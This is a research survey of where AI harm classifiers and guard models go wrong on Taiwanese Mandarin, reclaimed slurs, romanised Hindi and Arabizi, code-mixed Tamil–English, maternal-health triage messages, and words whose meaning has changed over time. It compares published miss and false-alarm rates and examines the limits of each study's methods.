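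The researchers first tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on 665 messages. It missed 58 of the 133 unsafe ones. About 69% of these misses were "gossip questions", a format common in Taiwanese internet slang in which the writer makes a point while appearing to ask for information. In one, the writer asked how many more years it would take for gay people to die out, now that they could marry. Another miss was a crude question about sex that used a Hokkien word written in Chinese characters.

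Both unfamiliar words and indirect meaning therefore contributed. The question about gay people contains no unusual words, so a classifier can recognise its hostility only if it has learned how people use such questions.

The researchers then trained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 local examples and called the result TWGuard.

| Model | Unsafe messages missed (of 133) | Harmless messages flagged (of 532) |
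|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 14 |
| TWGuard | 8 | 1 |

A smaller training set worked almost as well. Trained on only 1,078 examples, half of them unsafe, the model caught 97.7% of the unsafe messages and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. Local training did not seem to harm its general ability. Its F1 score on ToxicChat, a separate collection of messages to chatbots, was 0.645, compared with 0.538 for the original model.

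Some of this improvement may come from TWGuard learning the annotators' standard for what is unsafe, rather than understanding the language better, because the training and test messages came from the same sources and were labelled under the same rules. The model may also have learned to associate the style of the PTT forum with danger, since nearly all the unsafe messages written by people came from there. A language model wrote about half of the unsafe examples in the full dataset, and people then checked them.

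The researchers also used Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool to choose messages for people to label. They drew the harmless examples from messages with low scores. If both tools missed danger phrased in a local expression, the message probably never reached an annotator and could even have entered the dataset as a harmless example. The test may therefore leave out some of the hardest cases.

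Qwen3Guard made a different kind of error, which depended more on what counts as harm in each place than on dialect. When "controversial" was counted as unsafe, it flagged 21 harmless messages, 18 of them about politics. One asked a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and write a neutral speech about the war in Ukraine. The annotators considered this ordinary civic discussion, but a developer elsewhere might have deliberately set a stricter policy.

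### Slurs that communities have reclaimed

Linguists say that people reclaim a slur against their group when they use it to show pride or friendship. In November 2026, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts, 100 with a slur for Black people, 100 with a slur for gay men and 100 with an insult for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts used the word in a reclaimed sense.

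The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the systems agreed with the community members. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For all three words together, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the insult for women and worst on the slur for Black people, where nearly every score was below zero and the highest was 0.04. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general language models.

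WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AI2, flagged every reclaimed use and almost every insulting one. It was designed to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts, but a platform that used it to remove posts would remove all the reclaimed ones.

The comparison was not entirely fair. The community members were asked to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which makes a reclaimed reading more likely. Moderation tools such as WildGuard cannot take that assumption into account. Some of these tools also had to be scored indirectly, by counting any flag as a judgement that the word was an insult. The general models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, were older, and newer models may do better.

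Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and insulting use to the instructions. This helped some models but made Llama 3 and another model worse. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, improved most, after the researchers added a line to its policy allowing reclaimed language. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its risk scores fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for insulting ones, so the change could cause it to miss more real abuse.

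### Do the same people face both errors?

A classifier that gives messages in a dialect higher harm scores will usually flag more of the harmless ones and miss fewer of the harmful ones. In the 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, the classifier that over-flagged African American English missed 1.1% of the tweets in that dialect that workers had labelled offensive or hateful, compared with 7.9% of such tweets in white-aligned English. NSFW-T also caught more harmful prompts in African American English, but flagged twice as many harmless ones. OpenAI's tool, by contrast, missed more harmful prompts in the dialect without flagging more harmless ones.

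Speakers of African American English who use services with different filters can therefore face both errors, even if no single filter makes both more often for them. But a miss doesn't always harm the speaker. In the image test, the person writing in dialect asked for a harmful picture, so most of the harm would fall on other people. A miss puts the speaker at risk when the message describes their own emergency or suicidal thoughts. None of these studies tested such messages in African American English, so they can't show whether filters miss them more often in that dialect.

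The evidence that both errors affect the same groups is more direct for hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The services missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQ people, and flagged harmless posts about LGBTQ people and posts that used reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang found both errors in OpenAI's moderation tool. It often gave high scores to reclaimed uses of all three words, but scored many insulting uses of the word for women close to zero.

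Biased labelling could cause both errors at once. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could learn to flag ordinary speech by Black people and miss abuse directed at them. Adjusting its threshold would reduce one error but increase the other.

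Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and misses have the same cause, but they acknowledge that most of the evidence for the two errors comes from different populations. Over-flagging is best documented in English dialects, and misses in languages with little training data. In their test of five systems, one system made both errors most often in the same language.

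## What happens when people mix languages or write in another script?

When people mix languages or write their own in the Latin alphabet, a harm classifier receives text unlike most of its training data, even if every word is common and the meaning is clear. The most detailed measurements come from health messages in India.

### One sentence, several spellings

A woman who wants to say in Hindi that she will go to the market tomorrow could type any of these:

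| Form | What she types |
|---|---|
| Hindi script | मैं कल बाज़ार जाऊँगी |
| Romanised | main kal bazaar jaungi |
| Romanised, with other spellings | mai kl bazar jaaungi |
| Romanised and mixed with English | main kal market jaungi |

All four mean the same, but a lexicon in Hindi script would match only the first. A language model can do better because it has usually been trained on some romanised Hindi, but it can still misread a word like "main", which is Hindi for "I" here and also a common English word. Only the neighbouring words show which is meant. Some services detect a message's language first and then choose a lexicon or threshold to suit it, so the mixed version, "Main kal market jaungi", could get either the Hindi settings or the English ones.

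Spelling varies because people have no standard to follow and write what they hear. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) describes this for Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals. The numerals stand for sounds that English and French lack, as in "rani fer7ana" ("I am happy" in Algerian Arabic; *Sexism detection*, 2021). An earlier study of Algerian comments found 69 spellings of "inshallah" ("God willing"). Writers often drop vowels, so "7abibi" ("my love") can become "7bibi" or "7bbi". One spelling can also stand for two words, so "matar" may mean "airport" or "rain".

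Keleg and colleagues asked 189 Arabic speakers to spell everyday words from their own dialects. Each word received about 21 answers on average, with four to seven different spellings depending on the country. For many words, one spelling was clearly the most common. For قديم ("old"), 18 of 29 Tunisian answers were "9dim", while 9 of 14 Lebanese answers were "adim". The numeral 8 stood for a "gh" sound in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia but for "h" in Algeria and Morocco. A model that has learned one country's usual spellings could therefore still misread another's. The researchers recruited mainly through social media and academic mailing lists, so spelling in the wider population may vary more.

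Asking people to use their own script would not solve the problem. Some respondents pointed out that Arabic speakers who grew up abroad may be unable to read Arabic script. Others found Latin letters faster to type, or didn't want to change keyboards whenever they switched to French or English.

### Maternal health messages in two scripts

In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) measured how much romanisation affects medical triage. They worked with an unnamed Indian non-profit that answers questions from pregnant women, mothers and caregivers on WhatsApp. From about 133,000 conversations, they drew 3,153 messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. They report that romanised text made up 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones, although the counts in their sample give 82% for Hindi. Native script was somewhat more common in Kannada,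 Marathi and Nepali.

Annotators labelled each message "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information". In a check on 200 messages, independent labels agreed 87.5% of the time. Eight language models then labelled the messages using the same rules and list of emergency symptoms. The researchers scored the models by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels and gives common labels more weight.

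The five strongest models scored between 1 and 8 points lower on romanised messages than on native-script ones. The largest loss in a single language was 24 points, in Nepali. The loss depended on the model as well as the language. In Kannada, Qwen3-80B fell from 81.8 to 59.5, but GPT-4o fell only from 77.8 to 75.0. Even Sarvam, a model optimised for Indian languages, lost nearly 7 points overall. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

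People who type in Latin letters might also ask different questions or write less carefully. To rule out these explanations, the researchers took 453 prompts about emergency referrals from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that physicians had sorted by urgency. GPT-4o translated each prompt into all six languages in both scripts. Across five models, the romanised versions scored 5.4 points lower on average.

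The medical content was the same, so this is good evidence that the script itself matters, unless GPT-4o translated less well into romanised text. GPT-4o probably also spelled more consistently than a worried parent would, so we can learn little from this comparison about the effect of irregular spelling.

### What happens to the emergencies

Because a lower F1 score does not show which mistakes became more common, the researchers counted each type of error and averaged the results over four of the strongest models.

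| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |

The models recognised about two thirds of emergencies in either script. They labelled fewer romanised emergencies "non-emergency", which is the most dangerous mistake. But they labelled more of them "insufficient information", although they were instructed to choose "emergency" when unsure between those two labels.

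The effect on patients depends on how the service handles unclear messages. Suppose 100 women report an emergency in each script. If a nurse promptly reads every message labelled "emergency" or "insufficient information", about 85 of the women who used Latin letters get attention, compared with 79 of those who used native script. The service might instead leave unclear messages in the ordinary queue, or automatically request more details, which a woman who is bleeding heavily may be unable to give. In that case, about 35 of the women who used Latin letters have to wait, compared with 33 of the others.

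Most of the fall in the overall score came from non-emergencies. The models mislabelled a third of the romanised ones, about twice the share in native script. These errors are less serious individually, but every unnecessary follow-up takes time a nurse could spend on an emergency.

In these results, models miss about as many emergencies in romanised text as in native script, but in a different way. The two columns contain different messages from different people, so small differences between them may not come from the script.

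### Understanding a message and judging it

If the script causes the lower scores, changing it should raise them. The researchers used GPT-4o to convert the romanised messages into native script and also to translate them into English, as Noora Health's triage system does. They then repeated the test with two models.

| Messages | GPT-4o (weighted F1) | Qwen3-80B (weighted F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Native script, unchanged | 78.5 | 78.2 |
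| Romanised, unchanged | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanised, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Converting the romanised messages to native script removed almost all of the gap for Qwen3-80B and reversed it for GPT-4o. Medical content therefore does not explain why the romanised messages were harder to triage. GPT-4o probably tidied the spelling as it converted the text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of Latin letters from that of irregular spelling.

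GPT-4o improved at triage when it first converted the romanised text itself, so it must have been able to read much of that text already. It made less use of that ability when it had to give a label directly.

Khullar and colleagues looked for the same pattern in written reasoning. They had Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, write out its reasoning in English before labelling each message. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reasoning captured what the patient had said. In a small check, GPT-5.1's judgements matched a person's about 86% of the time.

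| Language | Romanised messages mislabelled | Share the model had understood |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 234 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 73 | 47% |
| Marathi | 62 | 39% |
| Nepali | 32 | 34% |
| Telugu | 153 | 26% |
| Kannada | 103 | 19% |

Across all six languages, about 45% of the model's labelling errors were on messages it had interpreted correctly. This was true of most errors in Hindi but only a minority in Telugu and Kannada. The judging instructions include an example of a misinterpretation in which a woman wrote in romanised Punjabi that she was seven months pregnant and could not feel the baby moving, but the model's reasoning described a seven-month-old baby who was not moving.

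A model can identify the warning signs in a message and still misjudge the urgency. In one HealthBench case, which physicians had classed as an emergency, a patient had a fever and stomach pain three days after colon surgery. Given the message in romanised Hindi, the model identified the operation, pain and fever as red flags. It then chose the middle label, for cases that might be emergencies depending on other facts, because the message lacked details.

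To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers kept only the HealthBench pairs in which the model had understood both versions. The native-script versions scored 74.8, about the same as English, and the romanised ones scored 70.9. The gap was 11 points in Kannada, but in Punjabi the romanised versions scored slightly higher. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show how it reaches its answer, so the model may not have understood some of the messages counted as understood.

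The labels were also less stable for romanised text. The four strongest models all agreed on 57% of romanised messages, compared with 67% of native-script ones. When the researchers increased the randomness of Qwen3-32B's answers, its labels changed more often for romanised messages than for native-script ones.

These results suggest different remedies for different languages. Training on more romanised text could help a model understand Telugu and Kannada messages. It may help less with Hindi, because the model already understood most of the messages it got wrong. Developers may instead need examples of romanised Hindi messages labelled with the right level of urgency.

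### A second look at unclear messages

The models' most common mistake with romanised text, choosing "insufficient information" too often, is at least visible to the service. Khullar and colleagues used this in a method they call uncertainty-based selective routing:

1. The model labels every message as before, and the system accepts each "emergency" or "non-emergency" label as final.
2. The system sends each message labelled "insufficient information" back to the model with new instructions. The model rewrites the message in clean native script, reasons step by step and chooses a label again.

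The researchers also tested the second step on every message, without the first.

| Method, romanised messages | GPT-4o: weighted F1 | GPT-4o: emergency recall | Qwen3-80B: weighted F1 | Qwen3-80B: emergency recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct labelling | 75.9 | 64.3% | 70.5 | 63.9% |
| Rewriting every message | 77.7 | 51.7% | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Rewriting only unclear messages | 82.5 | 69.3% | 76.4 | 71.5% |

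Routing raised emergency recall by 5 points for GPT-4o and almost 8 for Qwen3-80B. Only 24% of all messages needed the second step with GPT-4o, and 16% with Qwen3-80B. Some of the improvement probably came from giving the model a second attempt, since F1 on native-script messages also rose, by about 3 points for each model.

When every message was rewritten, GPT-4o's F1 score rose slightly, but the model missed almost half of the romanised emergencies. A service that compared only F1 scores would have seen an improvement and overlooked the missed emergencies. The step-by-step reasoning could also have caused these misses, because the second step combines it with rewriting. The earlier conversion experiment reported only F1, so it does not show whether conversion alone helps models find emergencies.

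Routing cannot catch an emergency that the model first labels "non-emergency", because the system never checks it again. Even with routing, both models missed around 30% of romanised emergencies.

### The estimate of two million errors

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the difference between scripts could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at the non-profit they worked with. They multiplied three figures:

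41 million people × 56% romanised messages × 8.6% lower performance ≈ 2 million errors

Each figure is a weak basis for a forecast. The 41 million are all the patients and caregivers the organisation's programmes have reached since 2014, and the calculation assumes each sends one message to an AI triage system. The same calculation for the 133,000 conversations behind the study gives about 6,400 errors.

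The 56% is the romanised share of a sample the researchers selected to cover all the languages, so the share in everyday traffic could differ. The 8.6% is an average loss across models and languages, but a service would normally choose one of the better models. GPT-4o lost 2.6 points overall, which would reduce the estimate to about 600,000. A fall in F1 also does not give the number of wrong labels.

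Most of the errors would not be missed emergencies, since the models' recall hardly differed between scripts. The estimate shows that a small difference can affect many people in a large service, but it does not predict how many patients would be harmed.

### Hate speech in two languages at once

Outside health, mixing languages can also change the type of error. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) trained a multilingual BERT model on English hate speech. Using thresholds chosen on English posts, their system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.8 and sent the rest to a human reviewer. They then tested 3,017 posts in English, in a Tamil-English mix, and in Tamil.

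| Outcome | English | Tamil–English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All posts sent to a reviewer | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |

Mixing the languages changed the decision for 26.5% of the posts. The system allowed less hate, mainly because it sent more posts to human reviewers. Of the hateful posts it had allowed in English, it sent 79% to a reviewer and flagged 12% when the languages were mixed. This protects users only if the platform has enough reviewers who can read Tamil. Otherwise, people who mix languages wait longer for a decision, and more of their harmless posts are flagged.

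The effect also depended on the classifier. Another model, MetaHateBERT, flagged 2.9% of the harmless English posts but 43.6% of the mixed ones.

A program generated the mixed posts, and some are unlike ordinary speech. The system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous", which is scrambled English with one Tamil word, "oru" ("a"). The researchers inspected 500 of the generated pairs and removed about a quarter of the original candidates, but did not check every remaining post. The false-positive rate for real Tamil–English posts could therefore be higher or lower.

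Naturally mixed text is harder to find. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026) uses other researchers' 2018 collection of 4,567 Hindi–English tweets, of which 1,656 are hateful. The mixing is natural, but the collection covers only one language pair on one platform. The paper leaves out tests of humour and sarcasm because earlier work found that translation often loses their meaning. A moderation service that translates mixed messages into English before checking them could miss a sarcastic insult for the same reason.

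### Missing evidence on Arabic in Latin letters

Models can understand at least some Arabizi. In *PingPong* (2026), several models summarised conversations in Algerian Arabizi and French. They sometimes wrote the summary in Arabic script instead of Arabizi, but generally kept the meaning. The same paper notes that most developers do not formally support Arabizi in training.

It is much less clear how well classifiers detect harm in Arabizi, although some data exists for testing this. Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni reviewed 54 Arabic datasets in *Toxic language detection* (2023). One consists of Arabizi text labelled for abusive language, among other things. Another, on hatred of African refugees in Algeria, marks each comment as Arabic, Arabizi, French or English.

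Leaving out text in Latin letters can make a test look more complete than it is. Assoudi (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, tested commercial moderation tools on 638 comments in Moroccan Arabic. Those from OpenAI and Mistral caught about 47% of the toxic comments, compared with 81% for a model from Assoudi's own company, Typica.ai. But Assoudi had first removed every comment written mostly in Latin letters and deleted the Latin letters from the rest, so a French insult in an Arabic-script comment disappeared before the test. The figures apply only to Arabic script, although many Moroccans also write in Latin letters.

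A larger benchmark from August 2026, *ArabicDialectSafety*, leaves a similar gap. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 24,051 harmful and harmless prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects. The best classifier they trained had an average F1 score of at least 0.95 in every variety except Moroccan, where it scored 0.85. They acknowledge that prompts written for a dataset may not capture the spontaneous mixing of languages online. The high scores may therefore not hold for someone who changes language mid-sentence.

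Sabadin and colleagues, whose guard models did little better than guessing on hate in romanised Hindi, conclude that error rates for mixed languages and scripts are largely unknown. Even health research has wide gaps. *Script Gap* does not cover Bengali, Tamil or Gujarati, which people also often romanise, and its real messages cover only maternal and newborn care. None of the studies described here measures how often a classifier misses suicidal thoughts or a disclosure of abuse in Arabizi or in naturally mixed text. To measure this, researchers would need real messages in their original spelling, labelled by speakers of both languages.

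## What happens with outdated words and words whose meaning has changed?

Wording also differs between generations. An 85-year-old and a 20-year-old in the same town may use different names for the same illness, and a harm classifier may misread either of them.

| Situation | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker uses an old word that the classifier never learned | "Mum has the ague again" (fever with shivering) | The classifier misses the illness |
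| An old word has gained or lost an offensive sense | "Spastic", once an ordinary medical word in Britain, became a common insult | The classifier flags a harmless description, or misses an insult in an old text |
| The word is newer than the classifier | "Gammon" (ham), a recent British insult for angry, red-faced men | The classifier misses the insult |

### Old words that the classifier never learned

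A classifier can fail on old medical names in two ways. "Ague" is rare in recent text, so a small classifier trained on recent messages has few examples to learn from. "Consumption" is common, so a classifier may confidently apply the modern meaning and miss the reference to tuberculosis. A large language model has probably learned the medical meaning of both words, because its training text usually includes many old books. But the tests with romanised Hindi showed that a model can interpret a message correctly and still misjudge its urgency.

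This is the least measured of the three situations. None of the studies described here tests a triage service on messages that use old medical names, or compares miss rates for older and younger writers. The closest evidence comes from historical documents.

*The InviTE Corpus* (Spliethoff, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,975 sentences from books printed in England between 1485 and 1603, a period of bitter religious disputes. Experts labelled 560 as insulting. The researchers trained several small models on the labelled sentences and gave two general language models only written instructions. The table's percentages for BERT come from the published error counts.

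| Model | Insulting sentences missed | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MacBERTh, trained on the sentences | 17% | 6% |
| BERT, trained on the sentences | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 42% | 8% |
| Qwen2 7B, instructions only | 12% | 36% |

MacBERTh and BERT are similar models and were trained for the task on the same sentences. The main difference is that MacBERTh was first trained on English texts going back to 1450, and BERT on modern English. MacBERTh missed fewer insults and raised fewer false alarms, so familiarity with the old language probably helped. *Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better* reports that historical models had a similar advantage over modern Dutch ones on early modern Dutch, in a task unrelated to harm.

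Irregular Tudor spelling ("woulfe" for "wolf") added to the difficulty of the vocabulary, and the models also had trouble with metaphors. Writers of the time often called Catholics wolves, for example, and a reader who doesn't know this could take the insult for a remark about animals. The experts also found the task hard. They agreed on 87% of the sentences that two of them labelled, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

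Old language does not always make insults harder to find. Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Across Time*, found that language models scored higher on early modern English insults than on a modern hate-speech benchmark. They attribute this to clearer labels in the historical collection. Adding rules and examples to the models' instructions helped more than adding definitions or historical context.

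Tudor English is also much further from modern English than the English an 85-year-old speaks today, so these miss rates can't be applied to older patients. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the "dropsy" and "oedema" swap with many old names and emergency messages.

### Words that became insults, or stopped being insults

A British charity for people with cerebral palsy called itself the Spastics Society until 1994, when it became Scope because "spastic" had become an insult. "Quaker", by contrast, began in the 17th century as a mocking name and is now an ordinary word for a member of the religious group.

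These changes can also affect health messages. An older person may still use "retarded" to describe a disability, as doctors once did. The message "My brother is retarded and he's having a fit" describes an emergency, but a service that runs a toxicity classifier before its triage classifier could block it as abuse.

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (November 2026), in *HALTT*, built a lexicon of English words that have both a neutral sense and an offensive one acquired over time. They narrowed down the candidates in several steps:

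1. They merged nine lists of offensive words into 21,263 entries. They then removed plurals, very short words and words without a detailed entry in Wiktionary, an online dictionary, which left 6,696.
2. They kept words with both an offensive and a neutral definition. Each word also had to occur at least four times in American newspapers from 1770–1964 and four times in online posts from 2001–2024. With very common words removed, 2,503 remained.
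3. A small language model read each word's definitions, without seeing the word, and judged whether they included both an offensive and a harmless meaning. This left 522.
4. Two versions of Google's Gemini 3 judged the words in two roles, as a linguist of the early 20th century and as a modern one. The researchers kept the 23 words that both versions had marked as changed at least once in ten runs. They then read examples of each word in use and removed four, leaving 19.

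The researchers hid the words in the third step because modern models tend to apply present meanings to past uses. The models learn mostly from recent web text, and developers then tune them to follow current moderation rules, so they are likely to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. A definition such as "delayed in development" does not trigger the same association.

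The role-play in the fourth step is less convincing. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that simply asking modern models to write as if they lived in the past gives convincing results. In the HALTT study, two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of the words they chose, and runs of different models shared about 5%. In the instructions for the historical role, the researchers also wrote that "retarded" and "snowflake" were not offensive. Both words are in the final lexicon, so their inclusion partly reflects what the researchers already believed.

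All 19 words moved from neutral to offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to the choice of texts, since newspapers rarely printed insults, while many of the modern posts came from extremist forums. Relying on newspapers can also make an old insult look new. "Swine" is in the lexicon, yet a character in Shakespeare's *Richard III* calls the king "this foul swine". The lexicon includes no words that have stopped being offensive.

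HALTT provides a lexicon but does not measure how often classifiers miss old terms. Developers could use it to check whether a classifier flags "snowflake" in a weather report but misses it when it is used as an insult for someone considered oversensitive.

In *CHRONOBERG*, Hegde, Paul and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in many more words, using English books from 1750 to 2000. For each 50-year period, a program estimated how positive or negative a word was by using modern ratings of the words used in the most similar ways. On a scale from −1 to 1, "asylum" fell from 0.27 to −0.65 and "homeless" from 0.11 to −0.56. But individual scores can be misleading. "Febrile", a medical word for feverish, rose from −0.58 to 0.33, although fevers are still unpleasant. Hegde and colleagues also state that current classifiers often fail to identify discriminatory language in historical texts.

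### Labels can be anachronistic too

In *LLMs as Annotators*, Zhao, Siro and Hollink (2026) tested language models on 2,090 excerpts from Dutch newspapers of 1890–1941. Each excerpt contained a term that people might now find offensive, and the models had to judge it by current standards. The researchers compared the models' answers with the majority view of human annotators.

With the instructions that gave the best agreement, GPT-4o missed about 24% of the offensive excerpts and flagged about 14% of the others. Its false alarms outnumbered its misses by nearly two to one because only about a quarter of the excerpts were offensive. Llama 3 missed about 17% of the offensive excerpts with the same instructions, but half of them with a simplified Dutch version.

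The models may have been right not to flag some of the excerpts counted as misses. "Marron" can mean a person who escaped slavery, but in some excerpts it had its older sense of "brown". "Homo" sometimes meant "human", not "homosexual". People flagged such excerpts more often than the models did, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the annotators may not have known the older senses. If so, the annotators applied present meanings to older texts, and a model that interpreted the word correctly was scored as wrong.

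Old texts can also cause false alarms. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) ran existing toxicity classifiers on historical documents and found that many of the highest-scoring texts were harmless by the paper's own standard. The classifiers reacted strongly to words related to violence, and the paper suggests that archaic language may also have raised some scores.

The project produced a new classifier, Celadon, for old language and scanning errors. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), its developers used a small set of human labels to adjust the instructions for Llama 3.1 8B, then trained Celadon on 600,000 text samples which that model had labelled. Llama 3.1 8B also missed 42% of the Tudor insults, though with different instructions and a different definition of harm, so Celadon could have learned to miss some of the same kinds of language.

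### New words and ageing classifiers

Every classifier stops learning unless its developers update it, just as the open consumer health vocabulary stopped growing in 2011. Researchers often report that hate-speech classifiers get worse over time, but the usual measure, F1, can exaggerate the decline.

In an early example, *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) trained an Italian language model on about 11,000 tweets from 2015–2017 that mentioned immigrants and other minorities, then tested it on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets each. The model's F1 score for hate speech fell from 0.56 in September 2018 to 0.33 in February 2019.

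However, the share of hateful tweets that the model missed fell from 47% to 29%. Over the same months, the share of tweets labelled hateful dropped from 32.5% to 8.6%. When hate is rarer, false alarms make up more of what a classifier flags, which lowers F1 even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. With September's error rates and February's share of hate, F1 would have been about 0.32, almost the same as the actual score.

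Florio and colleagues suspect that the number of tweets labelled hateful fell partly because the annotators' guidelines contained examples from earlier years. The labels may therefore have been out of date, like the classifier.

Testing an old and a new model on the same tweets is a fairer way to measure the effect of a model's age. For the February 2019 tweets, the researchers also trained a new model on about 10,000 tweets from the previous five months.

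| Training tweets | F1, hate speech | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 0.33 | 29% | about 24% |
| September 2018 – January 2019 | 0.43 | 46% | about 9% |

Recent training data cut false alarms by more than half, but the newer model missed more hate. It may simply have given tweets lower scores overall, which a lower threshold could correct. The difference also can't be attributed to new words alone, because the topics of the tweets changed with the news.

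### Twenty models, year by year

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, from a Singaporean collection. For most models, F1 on hateful posts fell over the period while F1 on harmless posts rose. The researchers suggest that the models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and fail to recognise newer ones.

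Here too, hate became rarer in the sample. One small model labelled almost every post harmless, so its scores imply that about 50% of posts were hateful in 2017 and about 30% in 2022. With these shares, the other models' published scores can be converted into approximate error rates.

| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 → 2022 | Hateful posts missed (estimate) | Harmless posts flagged (estimate) |
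|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.60 | 20% → 21% | 30% → 36% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 → 0.56 | 27% → 35% | 22% → 29% |
| Perspective API | 0.49 → 0.44 | 65% → 67% | 7% → 7% |
| mT0-large | 0.50 → 0.38 | 52% → 52% | 43% → 44% |

The researchers used mT0-large to illustrate the decline, but its error rates hardly changed. Of these four models, only FLAN-T5-xl seems to have missed clearly more hate in 2022, and that could be chance because, judging by the scores, the 2017 sample contained only about 120 posts. The year-by-year test is therefore weak evidence that newer language caused more misses. Most of the models were also trained on text written in 2022 or later, so much of the language in the posts was not new to them.

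### Swapping in a new word

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* better isolates the effect of vocabulary. It uses 341 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence replaces one word with a newer expression, such as "doomscrolling" (compulsively reading bad news online). Because the meaning stays the same, a model should give both sentences the same label.

Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o changed it on 9.4% and Perspective API on 2.9%. Perspective also had the highest F1 score on these sentences, 0.71. Some models never changed their verdict, but only because they gave every sentence the same label.

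These percentages include every changed verdict, even one that corrects a miss or causes a false alarm, so they are not miss rates. Many of the new expressions, such as "long covid", have nothing to do with hate. The experiment also doesn't test replacing one familiar word with another for comparison. Some models might change their verdict just as often after any small edit, as the medical models did when a rewrite added "really".

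### Do ordinary benchmarks predict these results?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the models on four established hate-speech benchmarks, which do not account for when a text was written. They then calculated rank correlations between these rankings and those from their own two tests.

| Benchmark | Correlation with the year-by-year test | Correlation with the new-word test |
|---|---|---|
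| HateCheck | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.19 |

Benchmark scores correlated somewhat better with one another, at an average of 0.36. Developers therefore had no good reason to expect the model with the best benchmark score to do best on the tests of changing language.

The negative numbers do not show that models with better benchmark scores do worse on newer language, because all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. The intervals are wide because only 20 models were tested. For HateCheck and the year-by-year test, for example, the interval runs from −0.59 to 0.13. The year-by-year posts also came from a different place and platform than much of the benchmark text, so time may not be the only reason the rankings disagree.

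## How well are under-served languages covered in practice?

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but the multilingual benchmarks in recent comparisons of guard models cover at most 28. For many other languages, the best evidence comes from interviews with people who use social media in those languages, moderate posts written in them or build classifiers for them.

### The same guard models on two benchmarks

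In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) tested guard models, including one from their own company, Ant Group, on two collections of multilingual prompts. PolyGuardPrompts is PolyGuard's own translated benchmark. RTP-LX covers 28 languages and was developed from an English collection of toxic text. The table gives recall as published and false-positive rates calculated from the published accuracy, recall and precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful).

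| Guard model | PolyGuardPrompts: recall | PolyGuardPrompts: false-positive rate | RTP-LX: recall | RTP-LX: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 2% | 39% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, "controversial" counted as safe | 75% | 3% | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 87% | 9% | 83% | 29% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 87% | 8% | 77% | 13% |
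| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 79% | 15% | 93% | 61% |
| SingGuard-8B | 89% | 10% | 86% | 19% |

Every model except Granite Guardian caught a smaller share of the harmful prompts in RTP-LX. The recall of GPT-5.1, a general language model from OpenAI, also fell, from 72% to 45%.

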